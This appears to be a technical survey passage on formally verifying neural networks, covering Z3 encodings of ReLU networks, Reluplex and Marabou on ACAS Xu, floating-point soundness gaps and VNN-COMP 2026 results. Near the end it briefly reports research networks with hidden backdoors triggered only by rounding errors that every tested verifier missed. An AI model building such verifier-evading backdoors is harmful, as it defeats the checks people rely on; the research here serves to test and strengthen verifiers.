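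Padhye and Wayne add that both projects describe only single-threaded code, so the furnace error, which needs two tasks, would be outside their scope. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) goes further with a proof for xv6, a small teaching operating system, that covers concurrency, interrupts and task switching. AI agents wrote 1.6 million lines of Rocq for this work. People can review most of the intermediate specifications less strictly because the final theorem does not mention them, and the agents could not use an error in one to prove a false final theorem. The proof is closer to what a controller with several tasks needs, although xv6 is much simpler than most industrial software.

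### Model checking when proofs are cheap

Proofs about specifications have also become easier to produce. Cheng and colleagues used AI agents to prove properties of important designs that had no such proofs, including agreement protocols that tolerate malicious participants. This weakens the case for using TLC to search small instances.

Helwer considers finite-state checkers to have been technically obsolete since the mid-1990s, when symbolic methods began to handle far larger models. In Helwer's view, their remaining advantages are that they are easy to understand and have two uses in testing real programs.

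Engineers can use the specification to generate tests and to check their results. TLC can list runs of the two controllers, including the one in which a heartbeat arrives late, and a test rig can then delay a real message at the same point. Trace validation then checks whether the specification allows the recorded run. A proof that the design is safe provides neither the tests nor a way to check their results.

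Both kinds of testing are hard to add to an existing program. A test rig must control the order of events, and the logs must capture the right variables at the right moments. Helwer knows of almost no systems, apart from the databases FoundationDB and TigerBeetle, whose developers planned for this from the start. Programmable logic controllers are easier to test this way because they run in cycles, and the end of each cycle is a natural point to record the state.

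## Why a neural network is hard for all three tools

A neural network computes a formula that can split into so many cases that SPIN and TLC cannot list them, and Z3 can handle only small networks. The file that stores the network's weights already defines this formula exactly, so nobody has to simplify it by hand, which seems to avoid the problem of matching a model to the code.

Researchers often use ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as a test case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) analysed the neural networks of an early prototype. Each network takes five measurements: the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network then scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak left turn, a strong left turn, a weak right turn and a strong right turn. The system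 gives the advice with the lowest score.

### Listing inputs with SPIN and TLC

SPIN and TLC examine one state at a time. If an engineer allows each of the five inputs 1,000 values, there are 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ combinations. A checker that evaluated a million of them per second would need about 32 years. The distance to the intruder ranges up to 60,760 feet, so its 1,000 values would still be about 61 feet apart, and the search would cover none of the distances in between. An exhaustive search over five 32-bit floating-point inputs would have to examine 2¹⁶⁰ bit patterns, or about 10⁴⁸.

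The input languages are a further obstacle. Promela has no floating-point numbers, and TLC calculates only with whole numbers. An engineer could multiply all the weights by 1,000 and round them, but would then be checking a slightly different network. With embedded C code, SPIN can run the real network, but it still has to run it once for each combination of inputs.

The usual remedies for state explosion do not help much. Partial-order reduction has nothing to remove, because evaluating a network takes only one task. Abstraction could reduce the heater's 1,201 temperatures to three because the rules compare the temperature with only two limits, but a ReLU network changes its behaviour wherever a neuron switches between zero and a positive output. A network with 300 neurons can have a vast number of these boundaries, and their positions depend on all five inputs together.

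The review *Model checking deep neural networks* (2025) lists 12 studies that apply model checking to neural networks, and none names SPIN or TLC as its tool. Several use a finite automaton that represents the network's behaviour, and others use binarised networks, whose weights can only be +1 or −1.

### Two neurons as a formula for Z3

Z3 can take a ReLU network as it is, because a weighted sum is linear arithmetic and ReLU is a choice between two linear cases. Consider a network with one input and two neurons:

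y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

An engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5, and gives Z3 the network with the negated property:

```
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const a Real)
(declare-const b Real)
(declare-const y Real)

(assert (and (>= x (- 1)) (<= x 1)))        ; permitted inputs
(assert (= a (ite (>= x 0) x 0)))           ; a = ReLU(x)
(assert (= b (ite (>= (- x) 0) (- x) 0)))   ; b = ReLU(-x)
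(assert (= y (+ a b)))                      ; the output
(assert (> y 1.5))                          ; the negated property
(check-sat)
```

The operator `ite` means "if, then, else", so a equals x if x is at least 0 and equals 0 otherwise. Katz and colleagues used the same encoding when they tested Z3.

A quick way to bound y is interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers:

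- x lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
- −x also lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1.
- The sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y is at most 1.5. An output of 2 would require x to be both 1 and −1, but interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons receiving the same x. In a deep network, such overestimates can build up from layer to layer.

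Case-splitting gives the exact answer. Call a neuron active if its weighted sum is at least 0, and inactive otherwise. Two neurons give four cases:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Constraints on x | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, so x = 0 | y = 0 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | x ≥ 0 and −x < 0 | y = x | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | x < 0 and −x ≥ 0 | y = −x | 1 |
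| Inactive | Inactive | x < 0 and −x < 0 | None | Impossible |

The constraints in each case are all linear, so the simplex method can handle them. Adding y > 1.5 produces a contradiction in all four cases, so Z3 returns `unsat`.

The two methods also work well together. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic shows that ReLU(−x) is 0 and y is at most 1. If x lies between −1 and 0, it gives the same bound. Interval arithmetic therefore needs only one split, at x = 0, to prove that y is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1.

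*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) distinguishes complete methods, such as SMT solving, from incomplete methods, which use approximations. Complete methods give precise answers but do not scale well. Incomplete methods can handle larger networks and are still sound, but they raise false alarms, as interval arithmetic did here.

### Up to 2³⁰⁰ cases

Each additional ReLU can double the number of possible patterns of active and inactive neurons. Ten neurons allow up to 1,024 patterns, and the 300 in an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Z3 does not have to check every pattern, since a learned clause can exclude many at once, but it can still run out of time on networks much smaller than those in common use.

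In *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026), researchers used Z3 to try to prove that small networks approximating the solutions of differential equations never produce a negative output. Z3 solved the problem faster for purely linear networks, but timed out on these proofs for networks with ReLUs. It could also produce exact counterexamples for small networks. The researchers attribute the timeouts to the case splits, and note that specialised verifiers use a network's structure in ways that Z3 does not.

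Complexity theory gives a reason to expect that no algorithm can avoid this growth for every network. The problem is to decide whether any permitted input leads to an output with a given property, where linear conditions describe both the permitted inputs and the property. Katz and colleagues presented a proof that this problem is NP-complete, which means that every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, and that every other problem with this feature can be translated into this one. A fast algorithm for all networks would therefore also give fast solutions to thousands of difficult problems in scheduling, routing and logic, which most researchers consider impossible.

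The proof starts from one of these problems, 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses with three statements each, such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy every clause. The proof turns the list into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false:

| Logical part | Calculation in the network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| not p | 1 − p | 1 if p is 0, and 0 if p is 1 |
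| p or q or r | 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r) | 1 if at least one input is 1, otherwise 0 |
| all m clauses | Sum of the clause results | m only if every clause gives 1 |

The verifier then has to decide whether the network can output m. If it can, any inputs that produce m are a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

The remaining difficulty is that a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. For example, the clauses "p or p or p" and "not p or not p or not p" cannot both be true. But if p = ½, each clause evaluates to 1 − ReLU(1 − 3/2) = 1, so the sum is 2, which wrongly indicates a solution.

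Katz and colleagues added neurons that were supposed to exclude such inputs, but these accept ½ as well. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out this flaw and use a different test for each input:

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ = 0.

The left side is the two-neuron function from above, shifted by ½ along both axes. It is zero only for x = 0 and x = 1, so the translation now works. Katz and colleagues had also repaired this part of the proof in a later article.

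Sälzer and Lange also corrected the other half of the proof, which concerns the evidence for a "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues had proposed the input itself as evidence, but had not shown that it can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of the active neurons. Given this list, the whole network is linear, and a computer can find a suitable input in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

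They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT, for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. A shallow network is therefore not necessarily easy to verify.

### What the worst case leaves open

NP-completeness describes how the hardest problems grow, and the networks in the proof are artificial. They have one input for every variable of a logical puzzle, whereas an ACAS Xu network always has five. This limits the number of cases that can really occur. In a first layer of 50 neurons, each neuron divides the five-dimensional input space along one flat boundary. Fifty such boundaries create at most

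C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,5) = 2,369,936

regions, where C(50,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 50 boundaries. Without the limit on inputs, there could be 2⁵⁰ patterns, or more than 10¹⁵. Later layers divide the regions further, but many of the 2³⁰⁰ patterns remain impossible.

A property usually also restricts the inputs, for instance to intruders that are close and directly ahead. Within a small input range, many neurons are always active or always inactive, and a verifier can replace each of them with a linear expression. Ordinary SMT solving also includes an NP-complete problem, the search for truth values, yet Z3 solves many large formulas quickly. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how hard a particular network is to verify.

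### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

The developers of ACAS Xu first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a size that raised concerns about using it on certified aircraft hardware. The prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which nine values are used. Each has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs.

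Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex, short for "ReLU with Simplex", for such networks. The ordinary simplex method begins with values that may violate some bounds and corrects them step by step. Reluplex treats the weighted sum and the output of each neuron as separate variables, which may temporarily disagree. The following example uses the two-neuron network with inputs between 0 and 1, and looks for an output between 0.5 and 1:

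1. All values start at 0. The output y is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. Because y = a + b, it also raises a, the first neuron's output, to 0.5.
2. The first neuron is now inconsistent, with a weighted sum of 0 and an output of 0.5. Reluplex raises the sum to 0.5.
3. This sum equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second neuron's sum, −x, becomes −0.5.
4. ReLU(0.5) is 0.5 and ReLU(−0.5) is 0, so all constraints hold and x = 0.5 is a solution.

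Reluplex found this solution without splitting into cases. It splits on a neuron only after five repairs to that neuron have failed to last. To show that no input between −1 and 1 gives y > 1.5, it would have to split, because no repair can succeed.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. They chose eight simple properties on two of the networks and allowed four hours for each. The table gives the times in seconds, and a dash means that the solver did not finish:

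| Solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yices | 1 | 37 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MathSAT | 2,040 | 9,780 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gurobi | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 93 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

All eight problems had a solution, so the comparison measures how fast the solvers find a suitable input and does not directly measure how well they prove that none exists. Reluplex's lead does not come only from its treatment of ReLU, because it also used floating-point arithmetic, which is faster than the exact fractions the SMT solvers used. The solver versions date from 2017, and Reluplex's developers ran the test. Still, Z3 solved none of the problems in 32 hours of allotted time, although the networks were tiny by current standards.

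Reluplex could also prove properties that matter for the aircraft's behaviour:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
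| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy, also seen in simulations, between the network and the original table. The developers planned to retrain the network.

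The 41 proofs in the second row required about 1.5 million case splits, or roughly 37,000 per network, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. After Reluplex had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the rest were often fixed as either active or inactive.

Proof time depends heavily on the size of the input region, so the number of neurons alone is a poor guide to how long a proof will take. In another test, Katz and colleagues asked whether the advice stays the same when each input changes by at most δ from a given point. For one point, the proof took six seconds with δ = 0.01 and about four hours with δ = 0.1 on the same network.

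Each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice. Proving that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision would also require a model of how both aircraft move over time.

### From Reluplex to Marabou

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou began as a new implementation of the same procedure, but its developers have since changed it fundamentally. By default, it now adds up how far the current values violate the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce this total to zero. If this fails, it splits on the neuron that appears to affect the total most.

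Marabou also calculates bounds through the whole network at every stage of the search. Its default method is more precise than interval arithmetic because it keeps each bound as a linear expression. For x between −1 and 1, a straight line above each ReLU gives

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves that y is at most 1.5 without any case splits. A general SMT solver receives the same network as a list of separate constraints and does not compute such bounds layer by layer. Today's leading verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, also combine linear bounds with case splits.

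Marabou can write a certificate when it finds that no input violates a property. The certificate contains a set of coefficients for each final case of the search, and each set combines the constraints into a contradiction, as in the example with the pumps and the fuse. Wu and colleagues report certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu problems, with more than 1.46 million final cases in total. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99 percent of these cases, and an SMT solver confirmed the rest. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that this checker uses floating-point arithmetic. Other researchers have built a checker with exact arithmetic, but it is slower.

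### When a proof about real numbers fails in the program

Rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations can affect a proof. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 simplex steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. Z3 avoids the problem by calculating with exact fractions.

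The other source of error remains even if the verifier is exact. Z3's `Real` variables are mathematical real numbers, while the deployed network usually calculates with 32-bit floating-point numbers. The proof therefore concerns a slightly different function. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The correct result of (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1, and 64-bit floating-point arithmetic produces it. But 32-bit floating-point numbers have only 24 significant binary digits, so the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴ and ends with 0. If it computes (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 instead, it gets 1 even with 32 bits.

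Suppose a neuron adds these three terms, and a heater switches off if the result is at least 0.5. Z3 would prove that the heater switches off, while the 32-bit program could leave it on. A verifier would need to know the order of the additions to predict the result. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the usual file format for such networks, does not specify this order, and that parallel processors can introduce further variation.

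In an early demonstration, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims (*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*). Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for a network computed in real numbers but unsound for the deployed one.

The practical effect depends on the size of the rounding errors. Murray (2026) examined a formally verified program that certifies image classifiers in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The program calculates a number L such that moving the input by a distance ε reduces the winning class's lead by at most L × ε. If the lead is 0.8, L is 2 and ε is 0.3, the lead cannot fall below 0.2, so the class cannot change.

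The certifier calculates exactly, but its certificates are guaranteed only for a network that does too, and real networks round their results. Murray found false certificates for three normally trained networks, but only for values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual values, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary digital images found none. When Murray deliberately changed one network's weights to increase the rounding errors, its accuracy hardly fell, but 24 of 9,549 certificates for test images were false. Rounding therefore seems a minor risk for a network that engineers trained themselves, and a more serious one for a network from an untrusted supplier.

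Murray proposes fixing this by requiring a larger lead that allows for the worst possible rounding error. The stricter check rejects some inputs that the original certifier accepts, but it still takes only milliseconds per input. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the experiments used a separate, unverified Python implementation.

The most direct approach is to verify the floating-point code itself. Z3 can translate floating-point operations into Boolean formulas, but an ACAS Xu network with 50 neurons in each hidden layer needs 13,000 multiplications, and each becomes a circuit with many Boolean variables. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 problems with neural-network code. In the basic configuration, ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750.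 CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts and 121 wrong ones. None of the other six reached a verdict on more than 197 problems.

Rounding also affects the annual competition for neural-network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only approximately. In principle, one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. The organisers now run the network on each counterexample in a fixed software environment. If the network's output misses the required range by no more than 10⁻⁴, the verifier still receives its points, but the counterexample does not invalidate another verifier's proof.

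Engineers can avoid part of the problem by converting the network to integer arithmetic, often eight-bit. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no overflow occurs, and engineers can describe the calculation exactly to an SMT solver such as Z3 using bit-vectors. The conversion changes the network's outputs slightly, so the proof has to be about the integer version that the machine will run.

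## Competition results for specialised neural-network verifiers

In 2017 Reluplex took 110 hours to prove one property for 41 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and it gave no answer for the other four. In results that Ladner and colleagues published in 2026, the French verifier PyRAT proved the same property for all 45 networks, in less than three seconds each. Faster hardware explains part of the difference, but the method has changed too. Specialised verifiers now calculate bounds for a whole network and split it into cases only where the bounds are too loose. The most successful of them, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for such tools, in both 2025 and 2026.

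### Bounds first, then branches

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5).

The output y rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. Interval arithmetic gives only y ≤ 1.

Linear bound propagation encloses each undecided neuron between two straight lines. If a neuron's weighted sum z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

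αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for every α from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper line for the first neuron is (x + 1)/2 and the lower line for the second is α(x − 0.5). Together they give

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = (½ − 2α)x + ½ + α.

The bound is valid for every permitted α, but its tightness depends on α. It gives y ≤ 3 with α = 1 and y ≤ 1 with α = 0. With α = ¼, the term containing x disappears and the bound is y ≤ 0.75. A deep network has an α for each undecided neuron, and α,β-CROWN improves these values in small steps, much as training adjusts weights.

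No choice of α proves y ≤ 0.6 here, so the verifier has to branch on an undecided neuron. It can split on the first one:

- If x < 0, both neurons are inactive and y = 0.
- If x ≥ 0, the first neuron's output is exactly x, and α = ½ gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Both branches stay below 0.6, which completes the proof. If either had failed, the verifier would have split it again. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, ends when the verifier proves every branch, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

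In a deep network, a split is usually on a neuron in a later layer and does not directly narrow the input range. α,β-CROWN therefore builds the split into the bound. In the branch where a neuron's sum z is at least 0, βz cannot be negative for any β ≥ 0, so adding it to an upper bound keeps the bound valid. A well-chosen β can cancel terms that made the bound loose.

Z3 first guesses which neurons are active, then checks the resulting linear constraints and learns a clause from each contradiction. α,β-CROWN first computes a bound that covers all combinations of active and inactive neurons, so it often needs no guesses. Its calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can carry out for many branches at the same time. However, it is less general and less exact than Z3, because it handles only networks and uses floating-point numbers instead of exact fractions.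 NeuralSAT, another specialised verifier, combines the two approaches by searching with learned clauses, as Z3 does, but using bounds for networks instead of a general arithmetic solver.

### The 2026 competition

Each task in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Researchers and companies propose benchmarks, which are groups of related tasks. The organisers ran the 2026 entries on cloud computers of equal cost. There were 3,373 tasks in 24 regular benchmarks and another 245 in six optional ones.

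A tool receives 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for a timeout, and −150 points for a wrong answer, so one error cancels 15 correct answers. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total for the regular benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
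|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
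| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94 percent of the regular tasks. Vibecheck came close with 92 percent, although its two developers had built it in two months with the programming assistant Claude Code. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT also took the first three places in the optional benchmarks.

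SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry. It first searches for a counterexample by repeatedly changing the input in the direction that pushes the output furthest from the correct answer, then tries bound propagation without branching. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 percent as many proofs. SuperSimple ran without a GPU and solved nothing on several benchmarks, so its lack of branching does not explain the whole gap. Still, finding an error in a network seems to be much easier than proving there is none.

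The ranking somewhat favours the leading team, the developers of α,β-CROWN. They proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators, and each team chooses the settings for its own tool.

The 2025 competition was smaller, with seven tools in the final ranking and 16 regular benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranks the tools in this order: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. NeuralSAT's fall from second to fourth place was due partly to penalties, without which it would have scored about 1,866 points and finished third. The scores do not measure progress between years because the tasks and competitors change, so the organisers are considering a fixed set of benchmarks.

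### ACAS Xu and the image networks

The ACAS Xu tasks no longer separate the leading tools. Three of them solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The image benchmarks were harder, but the size of the networks does not explain the results:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Tasks | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
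| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-100, very small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80.0% | 48.9% | 2.2% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35.0% |

For the traffic signs, every solved task ended with a counterexample, and no tool proved a single property.

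The percentages measure success on deliberately difficult tasks, so they do not indicate how often a verifier would succeed on an arbitrary image. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the benchmark's designers removed images for which simple bound propagation already gives a proof. For the vision transformers, they also removed images for which a thorough search found a counterexample.

### Small changes around chosen inputs

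Most of the image tasks concern local robustness. The verifier receives one image x₀ and a small number ε, and has to prove that the network chooses the same class for every image x with

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for each colour value i.

With ε = 1/255, each colour value can stay the same or move up or down by one level on a 256-level scale. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which allows up to 3³⁰⁷² digital images, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵. A proof covers all of these images, of which testing could check only a tiny fraction.

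The images the proof covers would all look the same to a person. The proof does not cover the same object in fog or from another angle, and it does not show that the assigned class is correct. One benchmark uses camera movements instead of brightness changes, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Other benchmarks have properties closer to those of control logic. These properties include the ACAS Xu rules, limits on violations of power-grid constraints, and bounds on the estimated remaining life of an aircraft part. One benchmark's properties must hold across a controller's entire permitted range of states, but its networks have only two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

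### Certified accuracy

For an image classifier, standard accuracy is the proportion of test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the proportion for which it is correct and a verifier has also proved that no change up to ε alters the result. One of the 2026 benchmarks comes from six networks that a researcher trained specifically to make such proofs easier. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

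| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

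The wide network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 classifies 85.37 percent of the images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 60.28 percent of all images and timed out on another 14.33 percent. The network also classifies the remaining 10.76 percent correctly, but for each of these images a permitted change leads to a wrong answer.

The true proportion of robust images for the wide network therefore lies between 60.28 and 74.61 percent, depending on how many of the images that timed out are robust. For the normal network, the same calculation gives a range of 66.04 to 72.62 percent. The ranges overlap, so the wide network's lower certified accuracy does not prove that it is less robust, and it may only be harder to verify.

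Networks trained to tolerate larger changes are less accurate. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for changes up to 8/255 misclassify more than 40 percent of unaltered images. At 2/255, the wide network has no guarantee for about 40 percent of the test images. An engineer using such a classifier in a machine would also have to deal with images outside the test set, on which nobody has run the verifier.

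### Why parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty

α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 task, although the network has 138 million parameters, almost 2,000 times as many as the vision transformers. One reason is the size of the permitted changes. Some tasks allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 colour values. Most of the 18 VGG16 proofs took less than 30 seconds, but three took about 18 minutes each.

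A large network can even be trivial to verify. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, construct networks whose first layer computes

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b).

If the permitted inputs lie between a and b, both neurons are inactive and the result is always t. The remaining layers receive only that value, so a verifier that calculates this bound exactly needs to evaluate them only once, however many there are.

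Conversely, a verifier can struggle with a simple function if many neurons are undecided. Suppose a neuron's sum z always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always active. The expression

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but it contains two undecided neurons. One of the 2026 benchmarks, ReluSplitter, contains networks that its designers modified in this general way. The modified networks compute the same function as before and are harder to verify.

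Another construction by Troxell and colleagues uses pairs of related neurons, with the sums w·x + b₁ and −w·x + b₂. Each sum can be positive or negative, but the two always add up to b₁ + b₂. If that total is positive, at least one of the two neurons must be active. A verifier that bounds each neuron separately allows both to be inactive, so it may fail to prove a property that follows from this constraint.

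Attention makes vision transformers difficult to verify too. The network calculates how strongly each part of an image should influence every other part, then multiplies these strengths by values that also depend on the image. Straight lines fit a product of two changing quantities poorly, so the bounds become loose. The benchmark stays manageable because its networks have only two or three layers, with three attention heads each, and use a simpler operation in place of one of the usual ones.

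### Wrong answers and planted counterexamples

For most tasks, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a valid counterexample and penalise the tool that reported a proof. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof earns 10 points.

The scoring can't distinguish a proof from a correct guess. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs, searches for the highest and lowest values, and reports a proof if these stay within the limits. Its developer states that such a result is not sound, because the search can miss the true extremes. SobolBox still received credit for 204 proofs and only two penalties. Most of those 204 properties are probably true, since sound tools also proved many of them.

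ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, typically in about one second each, including dozens that no other tool solved. But on a benchmark with known answers, it proved only one of 50 true properties. The transformer benchmark's designers removed images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore not reveal unsound tools. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but its score is weak evidence of that.

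Researchers therefore build tasks whose answers they know. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns logical puzzles with known answers into networks, in the same way as the proof that network verification is NP-complete. Half of its 100 tasks have a counterexample, and four tools solved all of them. The designers of SoundnessBench train networks with planted counterexamples that the usual search methods rarely find:

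| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |

CORA found none of the planted counterexamples, but it reported no false proofs. For a safety engineer, missing a counterexample is better than giving a wrong answer. The penalties are harder to interpret because Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers and missing counterexamples together. Agate's 955 penalties came largely from a late programming error that spoiled its counterexamples. The figures do not show how many of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties were for false proofs.

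Troxell and colleagues tested five leading verifiers on their own tasks with known answers and found several problems with numerical tolerances and a programming error. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden backdoors that only rounding errors can trigger. Every verifier they tested missed the backdoor in at least two of the networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that most wrong verdicts from general software verifiers were false alarms, including all 121 of CBMC's. One tool, PeSCo, wrongly declared 10 programs safe.

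### Tolerances and proofs that others can check

Under the 2026 tolerance rule, a near-miss counterexample can no longer make a correct proof count as wrong. Suppose a property requires y < 1 and the highest possible output is 0.99995. A tool that submits the input producing 0.99995 as a counterexample still earns points, but so does a tool that proves the property. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the permitted range. The organisers' reference calculation also rounds, so a borderline verdict may still depend on the software version.

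A more thorough safeguard is a certificate for each proof, like those Marabou produces. For the small network with the limit of 0.6, the certificate would consist of the split at x = 0 and the value α = ½ for one branch. A checker would confirm that the two branches cover every input and recalculate the bound in each.

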